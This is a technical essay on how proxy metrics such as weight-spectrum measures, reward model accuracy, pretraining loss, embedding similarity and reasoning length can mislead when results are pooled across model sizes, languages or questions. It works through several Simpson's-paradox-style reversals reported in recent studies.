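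AlphaHat also depends on how one happens to write down a network's weights. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) objects to weight-only measures on the ground that they lack invariance under changes that preserve the network's function. A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose two consecutive layers of a ReLU network have exponents of 2 and 4, and both have a λ_max of 10. AlphaHat is (2 × 1 + 4 × 1)/2 = 3. Now multiply the first layer's weights and biases by ten and divide the second layer's weights by ten. The predictions stay the same, but λ_max becomes 1,000 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second, and AlphaHat drops to (2 × 3 + 4 × (−1))/2 = 1. The average Alpha and the average log spectral norm do not change. (Rescaling units one at a time, instead of a whole layer, can change Alpha as well.)

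Ordinary training may rarely produce such lopsided layers, in which case AlphaHat could still rank trained networks usefully. But two networks that make identical predictions can have quite different AlphaHat scores.

### Can a balanced grid produce a reversal?

The contest forum had discussed Simpson's paradox before the reanalysis appeared. On 26 September 2020, rjohnson0186 (2020) questioned the contest's causal language in *Confusion About Contest Metric*. He argued that a measure computed after training cannot change the network, so the causal diagram should have arrows from every setting to both the measure and the generalization gap. The organizer answered that some measures can be causes, since a penalty on large weights works by changing such a measure. The contest was looking for a single quantity through which all the settings affect generalization.

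He added that the organizers had chosen the settings and that every value was equally represented, "so I don't think Simpson's paradox can happen here". The other user agreed completely. But in the diagram they had been discussing, depth affects both the measure and the gap, and a common cause like this is the usual source of a reversal.

A simple model shows what balance does. Let D stand for depth and H for another setting, such as dropout, both coded to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the sweep. Suppose the effects add up:

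proxy = aD + bH
target = cD + eH

Multiplying out gives the pooled covariance:

cov(proxy, target) = ac + be + (ae + bc) × cov(D, H)

In a balanced grid, every dropout rate occurs equally often at every depth, so cov(D, H) is zero and the last term vanishes. The covariance among networks of equal depth is *be*, and the pooled covariance is *ac* + *be*. The two covariances have opposite signs when *ac* and *be* have opposite signs and *ac* is larger in magnitude. Balancing the grid changes neither product, and Huang's exact condition for a reversal does not include balance.

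Task 2 has a fully balanced design, as do the nine runs at three sizes, whose correlation reverses when they are pooled. For Alpha and test accuracy in Task 2, *be* is negative, so *ac* must be positive and larger in magnitude.

Balance does rule out the third term. Suppose a proxy responds only to dropout and the target only to depth, so that a and e are zero. Their covariance is then zero in a balanced grid. If the organizers had used dropout mostly in their deep networks, the covariance would be bc × cov(D, H), and the proxy would seem to predict the target even though no setting affects both. Balance also prevents a split by depth from reversing the average effects of the settings themselves, so the organizer was right if he meant those effects.

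In the same post he said that, because every setting is known, one can directly measure the effect of a complexity measure by conditioning on the settings. This is an advantage over a collection of downloaded models, whose developers may not have disclosed how they trained them. It also makes a reversal easy to find, but only if someone checks the sign of the relationship within each stratum, which is not part of the contest's score.

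### Language models

Martin and Mahoney also took part in a larger test on text. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) trained 360 Transformers, the standard design for language models, to translate German into English. One grid combined five training-set sizes, eight learning rates and five widths, and a second used five depths instead of the widths. The target was the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches reference translations.

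Language models usually do not fit their training data perfectly, so a smaller generalization gap does not necessarily mean a better model. For example, a model with 10% training error and a gap of 5 points has 15% test error, while a model with 2% training error and a gap of 10 points has only 12%. Yang and colleagues therefore correlated 28 measures with both BLEU and the gap over each training run. Several shape measures correlated well with BLEU. Scale measures correlated with the gap, but their correlation with BLEU often had the wrong sign.

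This suggests that the two families predict different targets. But that cannot explain the contest results, because the contest's networks had training accuracies close to 100%, so their generalization gap was almost equal to their test error.

Yang and colleagues reject flipping the sign of a scale measure to make it usable, because the correlation is strong in the other direction in earlier sweeps. Their objection is sound for a team that wants one rule for all networks, but it is weaker for a team that has measured the sign in its own sweep and is choosing among very similar runs.

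The study also compared models that differ in only one setting. Shape measures did particularly well when that setting was learning rate or training-set size. When training-set size varied, scale measures did much better if they were divided by the square root of the number of examples, as in some theoretical bounds. But some of that improvement is automatic, because the division makes the measure fall as the data grow, and more data generally raise BLEU.

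When the sweep included the very high learning rates of 1.5 and 2.0, the overall trend between shape measures and BLEU ran against the trend within individual groups. Yang and colleagues describe this as potentially a Simpson's paradox. The badly trained models had low BLEU scores and pulled the fitted lines toward them. Learning rate is one of the fine training settings that shape measures are supposed to handle, so the contest's separation of scale and shape roles does not guarantee that a shape measure is safe to pool over such settings.

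The study advises keeping poorly trained models from biasing the result. Dropping runs because their BLEU is low selects on the target and can itself distort the correlation. An alternative that does not select on the target is to drop all runs above a learning rate fixed in advance, though this narrows the range of the sweep.

Depth, which caused the reversals in Task 2, could not be tested here. BLEU barely changed between 4 and 8 layers, so the study left depth out of its single-setting comparisons. It did examine depth in 24 small published versions of BERT, arranged in a grid of six depths and four widths. One shape measure comes from fitting a power law with an exponential cutoff,

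density(λ) ∝ λ^(−β) × e^(−kλ)

and uses the cutoff rate k, which should be smaller in better models. It correctly favoured wider models but wrongly favoured shallower ones. Yang and colleagues call this another form of Simpson's paradox, though no pooled sign is involved. The measure simply has opposite signs along two axes. The error of the same fit got both axes right.

Across eight families of published language models, shape measures generally ranked models better than scale measures, but no measure had a particularly strong rank correlation. Larger models within a family counted as better in this comparison, so a measure could succeed by tracking size alone.

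### Advice since the contest

Later work on these measures still mostly restricts them to similar models. *SETOL* (2025), which develops a theory of why the heavy-tailed measures work, recommends the average Alpha for studying a single model when only the regularization settings vary. It also says that Alpha works very well for comparing different transformer models, which is a broader claim than the contest data could support.

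*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) recounts earlier findings that norms and AlphaHat strongly predicted the quality of image models "when comparisons are made within-group". AlphaHat's near-zero correlations in Task 1 don't fit this pattern, and LogSpectralNorm fits it only if correlations of either sign count.

*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) points out that Martin and Mahoney's correlations across published models did not establish a quantitative relationship under controlled conditions. It uses the tail exponent to diagnose wrongly labelled training data, and finds that the predictive power of spectral measures depends mainly on whether the networks differ in data quality or in hyperparameters. A team that has checked Alpha on networks with different amounts of label noise therefore still needs to check it on networks trained with different learning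 rates before using it to choose a learning rate.

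## Comparisons across model scale

Depth caused the reversals among the contest networks. Among language models, the most likely cause of a reversal is scale, meaning parameter count or training compute. Larger models usually do better at almost everything, so any measurement that also changes with size will correlate with quality across sizes.

### Preference training

Developers often fine-tune language models on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. Direct alignment methods do this without training a separate reward model. Instead, they derive a score, the implicit reward, from the language model itself:

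implicit reward = β × log[π(response)/π_ref(response)]

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability it assigned before this training, and β sets how closely training holds the model to its starting point. Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher implicit reward. It is a tempting proxy because it requires only the preference pairs and the model's probabilities.

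In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared this accuracy with the quality of the resulting models. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) that apply different loss functions to the gap between the two implicit rewards. They evaluated each run after one pass through the data and at four earlier checkpoints, for up to 105 models per method. The target was the win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

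For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size. Larger models both fitted the preference data better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues saw no relationship, so the association vanishes within sizes but does not reverse. They report scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so they could have missed a weak relationship in either direction.

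Even at one size, the comparison mixes seven values of β and five stages of training, which may hide some patterns. Win rate rose and then fell as training moved a model away from its starting point. At 6.9 billion parameters, most runs with a loose limit on this movement peaked within the first quarter of the data. If accuracy at five checkpoints were 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%, and win rate were 40%, 50%, 55%, 50% and 40%, the correlation would be zero, even though both rise over the first three checkpoints. It is unknown whether this happened in the Pythia runs, but if it did, accuracy would be useless for deciding when to stop training. The training loss was no better a guide than accuracy.

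### Accuracy of separate reward models

In the more traditional procedure, a team trains a reward model on preference pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model (the policy) to produce responses with high reward. The reward model's accuracy is again the share of comparisons it gets right, and public leaderboards rank reward models by it. Three studies compare this accuracy with the quality of the trained policy, but none pools policies of different sizes.

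The most favourable result comes from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which also served as the initial policy, and flipped a different share of the preference labels in each one's training data. They used each reward model in turn as the "golden" standard of quality, with the other nine as imperfect stand-ins. The target was the gain in golden reward from training the policy on a stand-in, divided by the gain from training it on the golden model.

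Accuracy had a Kendall's tau of 0.66 with this target when the policy generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, and 0.47 when it was trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Differences in size can't explain either figure. But the reward models differed by design only in the amount of label noise, which harms both accuracy and the policy. Public reward models also differ in data and base model, so accuracy may predict the target less well for them.

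Wen and colleagues also tested the effect of measuring accuracy on different prompts from those used to judge the policy. When the policy kept the best of several answers, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with performance on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompts. With PPO, matching the category did not help, and accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with performance on them. Mismatched prompts weakened the relation in some settings, but every correlation between categories was still positive.

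*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how a more accurate reward model can be worse for training. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for the policy's responses. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so a model can rank them all correctly and still give nearly the same reward to everything the policy is likely to write, which leaves the policy little to learn from. The paper proves a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. This bound is proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold.

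To test this, they kept the initial policy fixed, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and trained five reward models from it. Each reward model differed in how many of its training pairs came from the policy's own responses, and the rest came from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by taking the ground truth (a strong reward model used in place of human judgement) and shrinking the differences between its rewards without changing their order.

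| Training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Constructed model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback.

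The −0.28 depends on the constructed model. The published rank correlations determine the order in which the six reward models finished. Among the five trained ones, accuracy on the policy's own responses has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the improvement, while accuracy on UltraFeedback has one of −0.3. Five models are very few, but the positive correlation suggests that pooling the trained models with the constructed one produced the negative sign. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can vary with the choice of reward models. The negative correlation for UltraFeedback has a different cause, which is that training on more of the policy's responses lowers accuracy on other responses while making the reward model more useful to that policy.

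Results also depend on training length. Reward variance mainly affects how fast the policy improves, so an inaccurate reward model can be ahead after a few passes and fall behind later, when the policy begins to exploit its mistakes.

### A negative correlation with a benchmark

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues found a negative correlation between accuracy and improvement using 13 public reward models. They trained four small language models with each reward model, always for two passes over the same UltraFeedback prompts. They calculated the correlations separately for each language model and measured accuracy on two sets of prompts: the training prompts and RewardBench2, a public benchmark. They used a single strong reward model to supply the correct answers for both sets and to measure improvement. The table shows the Spearman correlations between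 accuracy and improvement derived from the published results.

| Language model | Accuracy on RewardBench2 | Accuracy on training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.89 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Shang and colleagues attribute the negative correlations on RewardBench2 to the mismatch between its prompts and the training prompts. The table partly supports this. Switching to the training prompts raises the coefficient for all four language models, but two remain negative, so mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

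Pooling across model sizes isn't the cause either. Each coefficient describes a single initial policy. The reward models range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but among the five with 8 billion, accuracy on RewardBench2 correlates negatively with improvement for all four language models. Ranking only reward models of equal size by benchmark accuracy would therefore still have favored those that tended to produce less improvement.

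Part of the remaining problem is that some reward errors are harmless or even helpful. A policy can get stuck producing mediocre responses if they are much more common than excellent ones, and a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre ones very low can prevent this. Shang and colleagues devised a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes if every inferior response scores below the policy's average. This version usually correlated better with improvement, but the correlation was still below 0.4.

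The effect of a reward model can also depend heavily on the policy. Of the 13 reward models, one with 1.8 billion parameters improved OLMo the most but made Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3 much worse than before training, so no single accuracy score could rank it correctly for every policy.

### Pretraining loss and later performance

Pretraining loss is probably the most widely used proxy in language modelling. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order. As models and datasets grow, loss usually falls while performance on practical tasks improves. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) notes that this encourages researchers to treat loss as a stand-in for that performance.

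The agreement cannot be perfect, because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. Model A gives its preferred token a probability of 60% and is right 70% of the time, so its loss is 0.63. Model B gives its preferred token a probability of 99% and is right 80% of the time, but its confident mistakes raise its loss to 0.93. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that a more confident model has better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

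**Equal loss.** *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that models with the same pre-training loss can differ in downstream performance, even at a fixed size. It examined models whose loss had almost stopped falling. Larger models did better on downstream tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, though matching by loss does not isolate the effect of size. Among models with the same architecture and loss, those trained for longer did better, as did those trained with a standard algorithm instead of one designed to find models that transfer badly.

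*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two language models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 layers and a width of 2,048, the other with 256 layers and a width of 1,024. Their layers contain about the same number of weights, because that number grows roughly with depth times the square of width. The wide model had clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks. Training loss therefore misranked two models that differed in shape but were nearly the same size, though this is only one pair.

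**Weight decay.** In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied only weight decay, keeping model family, size and training tokens per parameter fixed. They then fine-tuned each model on six reasoning datasets. The table gives the best weight decay by each criterion.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Lowest pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
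|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Loss fails most clearly in the bottom row. Weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, but the model with the lowest loss was the worst of the three after fine-tuning, so loss put two of the three pairs in the wrong order. Still, Han and colleagues found that lower loss tended to go with better results within groups, though they call their correlations only suggestive because no group has more than ten models. At most, this is a case of mixed signs. Loss was a poor guide to choosing weight decay for the heavily trained model, but a reasonable guide to most of the other choices.

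**Training length.** Loss usually keeps falling as pretraining goes on, but the model can become harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports this "catastrophic overtraining" in models of several sizes and architectures, and its theoretical analysis suggests that the damage is worst when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from pretraining. This may not conflict with the 2022 result that longer training helps at equal loss, because the 2022 models had reached a plateau in loss and the comparisons involve different models and tasks. The effect of further training may change sign as training goes on.

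The same pattern occurs outside language. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) trained models on recordings of the brain's electrical activity and fine-tuned them at various checkpoints. In one model, the loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 between the 29th and 49th pass through the data, while accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Another model's accuracy fell by about two points in the same way, with declines on 16 of 23 tasks. A third model also got worse when the researchers left its weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, so the problem is not confined to fine-tuning.

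**Batch size.** Loss can also rank settings well. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared batch sizes in models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Validation loss was lowest at a batch size near 64 for all three models. Scores on downstream tasks were also best near 64 wherever they formed a smooth curve with one optimum. Those scores were in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts the text of the answers, so they are closely related to the loss. Accuracy on the same tasks was noisier and supported the result less clearly.

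These studies show that pretraining loss can misrank otherwise similar models, which is enough to mislead a team choosing a checkpoint or a weight decay. None of them reports a correlation that changes sign when model sizes are pooled, so they do not establish Simpson's paradox for pretraining loss.

### Loss across generations of models

Developers have recently proposed comparing their strongest models by loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for perplexity as a shared metric that could inform safety standards, and he published OpenAI's measurements. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the measurements cover 13 models, all tested on the same fixed set of text from OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year.

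Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

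The long decline in loss and the example of o3 are compatible. Successive generations have differed in size, data and reinforcement learning at the same time, so loss and capability have improved together. The trend helps in judging whether a new generation is likely to be much stronger than the last, but it is a poor guide for comparing two models with similar loss. A cap on loss would make such comparisons common. If every developer trained up to the cap, the differences between their models would come from factors that loss doesn't measure.

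### How much a few sizes can establish

Most comparisons across scale include very few sizes, because each additional one is expensive. With three sizes, a measurement unrelated to quality has a one in six chance of ranking them perfectly. Training more models at each size does not reduce that chance, though it does improve comparisons within a size. Rafailov and colleagues had up to 35 models per size and method, but only three sizes. Their finding that accuracy doesn't track win rate at a fixed size is therefore better supported than any estimate of how the two change with size.

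Other settings also change with model size. In the weight decay study, the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss was 0.5 for the two smaller Llama-2 models and 1.0 for the largest. Tuning each size separately is good practice, but it would vary weight decay together with size, and weight decay has its own effect on fine-tuning. Using one value throughout would leave some sizes badly tuned. Either way, the difference between sizes is not due to parameter count alone.

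Large differences in ability between models can make a useless proxy look predictive. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) studies when an offline test score can replace a trial of a change to an AI system. It proves that a score can appear strongly predictive when two classes of change are pooled, even if it has no predictive power within either class. Pooling can also hide predictive power. In the paper's simulation, the score explained 72% of the variation in outcomes in one class and 2% in the other, but 27% in the pooled data, which understates the first and overstates the second. The paper's extreme case is a benchmark validated on models of very different ability and then used to judge small product changes.

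Scale comparisons are more useful when a study trains the same settings at two sizes and checks whether the ranking carries over. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with five randomly chosen configurations, training models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 and Kendall's tau was 0.80, so nine of the ten pairs were in the same order. Random rankings would agree this well only about 4% of the time. The exceptions were systematic, as learning rates above 0.000005 could look promising on the small model but cause the large one to overfit. A team that relied on the small model alone might therefore choose too high a rate.

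## Test results pooled over models, languages and problems

Reversals can also come from variables other than training settings. A correlation may pool results from several pretrained models, test languages or exam questions, and any of these can shift the proxy and target as much as depth or model size can.

### Choosing a source language

Many African languages have too little labelled text to train a classifier. Developers instead fine-tune a multilingual model on one language (the source) and apply it to another (the test language) without further training. Some sources work much better than others, and trying them all is slow. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, tested five similarity measures as proxies for how well a source will work.

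The cosine gap had the highest average correlation of any measure. The model first turns 1,012 sentences and their translations into vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine gap is the average similarity between a sentence and its own translation, minus the average over all pairings of a sentence in one language with a sentence in the other. A large gap means that the vectors of a sentence and its translation are, on average, much more similar than those of unrelated sentences.

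Idris and colleagues ran 816 transfer experiments with 12 languages, three models and three tasks. In one task, entity recognition, the model had to find dates and the names of people, organizations and places in news text. The target was the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the entities and reports few false ones. There were 132 results per model on this task, one for every ordered pair of source and test language.

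| Model | Parameters | Spearman correlation of cosine gap and F1 | Mean cosine gap | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 126 million | 0.60 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| AfroXLM-R | 550 million | 0.37 | 0.010 | 0.55 |
| Serengeti | 278 million | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| All 396 results | | −0.18 | | |

This is an aggregation reversal. Within each model, source languages with a larger gap tend to transfer better, but AfriBERTa has by far the largest average gap and the lowest average F1. Across the three models, average gap and average F1 have a Pearson correlation of −0.95, which outweighs the positive relation within each model when the data are pooled. The reversal depends on AfriBERTa. AfroXLM-R has a larger average gap and a higher average F1 than Serengeti, so pooling only AfroXLM-R and Serengeti should leave the correlation positive.

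Mean F1 rises with parameter count, but three models are too few to show that size is the reason. AfriBERTa's pretraining data covered only six of the 12 languages, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern. AfriBERTa averaged 0.40 F1 on test languages that were in its pretraining data, while AfroXLM-R averaged 0.47 on languages that were not in its own.

The gap probably differs between models because, in many language models, all sentence vectors point in roughly the same direction. Every cosine similarity is then close to 1, and the gap is small even if each sentence's nearest neighbour is its translation. A gap of 0.01 may therefore be large in one model and small in another.

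The evidence is weaker than a reader might expect from 396 results. Idris and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they cannot separate the effect of a language pair from random variation in fine-tuning. The 132 pairs also come from only 12 languages, each of which appears in 22 pairs. The reported p-values, all below 0.001, were calculated as if the pairs were independent, and confidence intervals that accounted for the shared languages would be wider. The correlations within models are also positive in a second task, labelling parts of speech, at 0.56, 0.49 and 0.47, but Idris and colleagues report the reversal only for the cosine gap in entity recognition.

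They advise developers to calculate the correlation separately for each model. Even that is rather coarse for choosing a source language, because it pools 12 test languages and a developer already knows which one they are working with. With AfroXLM-R, the correlation is 0.44 for test languages in the model's pretraining data and only 0.09 for the others. A more direct check is to rank the 11 possible sources for each test language. The source with the largest gap was the best one for six of the 12 test languages with AfriBERTa, four with Serengeti and three with AfroXLM-R, compared with about one expected from random choice.

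### Pooling over test languages

Pooling over test languages can distort a correlation even with a single pair of models. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) studied when to pass an input from one model to another that needs about eight times the computation. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 9,000 test examples in 15 African languages.

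The proxies describe the vectors that a network produces for the tokens of an example. Angular dispersion is high if the vectors point in many directions, and effective rank estimates how many dimensions they occupy. One target was how much switching from the smaller model to the larger one raised the probability of the correct answer. The other was the change in correctness, which is +1 if switching corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong and 0 otherwise. All correlations control for the smaller model's confidence, the number of tokens and how finely the model splits words into tokens.

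| Proxy | Target | Pooled | Within languages | Adjusted p-value within languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion | Gain in probability | 0.296 | 0.061 | 0.0000002 |
| Effective rank | Gain in probability | −0.009 | −0.127 | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Effective rank | Change in correctness | 0.050 | −0.027 | 0.28 |

In the first row, pooling inflates a weak association that remains within languages. Ogunade describes the relationship as manufactured by pooling, which is less accurate. At this layer of the network, 76% of the variance in angular dispersion lies between languages. In the second row, pooling hides an association that has a 95% interval from −0.147 to −0.106 and the same sign in 12 of the 15 languages.

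The sign change in the third row is much less certain. Based on the sample size, the interval around −0.027 would run from about −0.05 to −0.01, which excludes zero. But Ogunade screened 27 proxies, including effective rank at this layer, and the association is not significant after correction for that number. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the calculation treats the languages as independent even though their test sets are translations of the same sentence pairs.

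Differences between languages are too small to explain the last two rows alone. Languages account for 4% of the variance in effective rank and 13% of the variance in the gain in probability. By the covariance identity, they could move a correlation of −0.127 only to about −0.045, short of −0.009. The controls probably account for the rest. Effective rank depends partly on sentence length, so holding length fixed removes some of the variation in rank within languages. This may raise the languages' share of the remaining variance well above 4%. Ogunade sensibly recommends reporting the between-language share next to any pooled correlation. If the correlation includes controls, one should calculate the share after applying them.

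None of these signals was useful in practice. Ogunade tested routing in the 11 languages where the smaller model did better than chance. Sending 60% of inputs to the larger model gave at most 54.5% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for sending all of them.

A much larger contrast appears in *The Reliance Hypothesis* by Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026). They gave four language models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages and had them write out their reasoning before answering. They then replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite and measured how far the log-probability of the original answer fell. A large fall means the answer depended on the written reasoning.

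On knowledge questions, the models' confidence in their answers had a correlation of −0.97 with how much they relied on their reasoning across the eight language means, but the correlation within a language averaged −0.01. Restriction of range cannot explain the difference, because the slope was −10 between languages and about zero within them. Since the association vanishes within languages, average confidence could help a team find the languages in which a model relies on its reasoning, but confidence could not help it find the individual answers for which the model does so.

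The −0.97 comes from an especially favourable setting. Over all 216 combinations of measures, interventions and question types, the correlation averaged 0.47 in absolute value between languages and 0.06 within them. There are also only eight languages, and Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the variation in how much training text exists.

### Pooling over tasks

*What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (Konca and Mehler, 2026) reports the same problem in an analysis of up to 527 browsing sessions, in which 424 university students researched a question online and wrote an answer. The four questions included whether cell-phone towers endanger health and whether Tetra Pak cartons are recyclable. A statistical model predicted each answer's rating from 17 linguistic features of the web pages the student had opened.

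| Rating | Correlation of predicted and actual rating, pooled | Within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 0.415 | 0.015 |
| General response quality | 0.126 | −0.029 |
| Coherence | 0.150 | −0.047 |

Students who work on the same task tend to open similar pages, so the features help identify the task. Average ratings also differ between tasks. The model can therefore predict ratings fairly well over all sessions even if it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones on the same task. Two of the correlations change sign within tasks, but they are so close to zero there that they are better described as vanishing than as reversing.

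Ordinary cross-validation did not reveal the problem, even though the predictions in the table are all for sessions the model had not seen in training. The gap was about as large when Konca and Mehler also put all of each student's sessions in either the training set or the test set. Neither precaution helps, because all four tasks appear in both sets.

Konca and Mehler repeated the comparison for 576 combinations of features, statistical models and ratings. The pooled correlation was significantly higher than the within-task one in 525 of them, with a median difference of 0.169. The result therefore does not depend on one choice of method, but these are not 525 independent confirmations, because the combinations reuse the same sessions. When they standardized the ratings within each task before training, the median difference fell to 0.008.

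A real signal can still correlate with its target within a task. Features of the students' own written answers had a within-task correlation of 0.32 with general response quality, even on a task that was not in the model's training data. Some association is expected because the ratings are based on the same text. Four tasks are too few to show how large the pooling effect would be in other assessments.

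### Reasoning length and accuracy

Pooling results over a test's questions mixes questions of different difficulty. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed records of two Llama 3 models that had answered each question in two mathematics benchmarks 10,000 times. Differences between questions accounted for 41% to 61% of the variance in correctness. By the covariance identity, a proxy that measured only how hard each question is could therefore have a pooled correlation of 0.64 to 0.78 with correctness, yet be useless for choosing among answers to the same question.

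The length of a model's reasoning is at least partly a proxy of this kind. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, and developers have often taken longer reasoning as a sign of better performance. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) tested this with four open models and 20 answers per question in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*. The table gives their averages over three mathematics contests. The last two columns divide the questions into thirds by each model's success rate.

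| Model | Mean tokens | Accuracy, random answer | Accuracy, shortest answer | Accuracy, longest answer | Tokens, easiest third | Tokens, hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 12,270 | 47.7% | 63.4% | 28.9% | 5,700 | 16,600 |
| R1-32B | 11,218 | 55.5% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 5,300 | 15,700 |
| QwQ-32B | 14,685 | 68.9% | 71.1% | 56.7% | 8,400 | 22,300 |
| R1-670B | 18,954 | 78.2% | 83.3% | 58.9% | 13,000 | 28,400 |

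Across the four models, mean length correlates at 0.91 with the accuracy of a random answer, so models that think longer tend to do better. But among one model's answers to the same question, the shortest is more accurate than the longest by 14 to 35 percentage points. There are only four models, and they differ in size and training as well as in length. Hassid and colleagues report no coefficient pooled over models, so their results show opposite signs between and within models but don't document a reversal caused by pooling. Pooling every answer might well give a negative correlation, because lengths vary more within a model than between models.

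If we take questions as the strata, no reversal occurs at all. Each model spent two to three times as many tokens on the hardest third as on the easiest, and it was less often right there. Difficulty thus adds to the negative relation among answers to the same question. Other comparisons across questions agree:

- *GIM* (2026) reports that token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty in essentially every model it tested.
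- *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) combined six datasets and found that longer answers were more often wrong, including answers that finished well before the length limit.
- *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) gives an average correlation of −0.59 between token count and accuracy, over eight model variants and four benchmarks. This figure compares bins of answers, so the correlation for single answers is probably weaker.

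Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) collected 16 answers per question from each of ten models. It subtracted each question's mean from both length and correctness before correlating them, and left out questions that a model always or never solved. Shorter reasoning still went with higher accuracy in most models, in both mathematics and science. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), wrong answers were longer than right answers to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens in one model and 5,910 in another. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared ways of choosing one answer from several. For one model with 7 billion parameters, choosing the shortest answer gave a score of 66.7% on a mathematics contest, compared with 36.7% for choosing the longest.

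The relation between length and accuracy is sometimes curved. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked ten answers to each question by length and found that accuracy was highest at a moderate length, since very short answers often lacked necessary steps. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly for questions a model solves only some of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of correct answers.

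The tendency for correct answers to be shorter also has exceptions on very hard questions. In the hardest third of a science benchmark, Hassid and colleagues found that correct answers were no shorter than wrong ones. For R1-32B, correct answers averaged 8,300 tokens and wrong ones 7,800.

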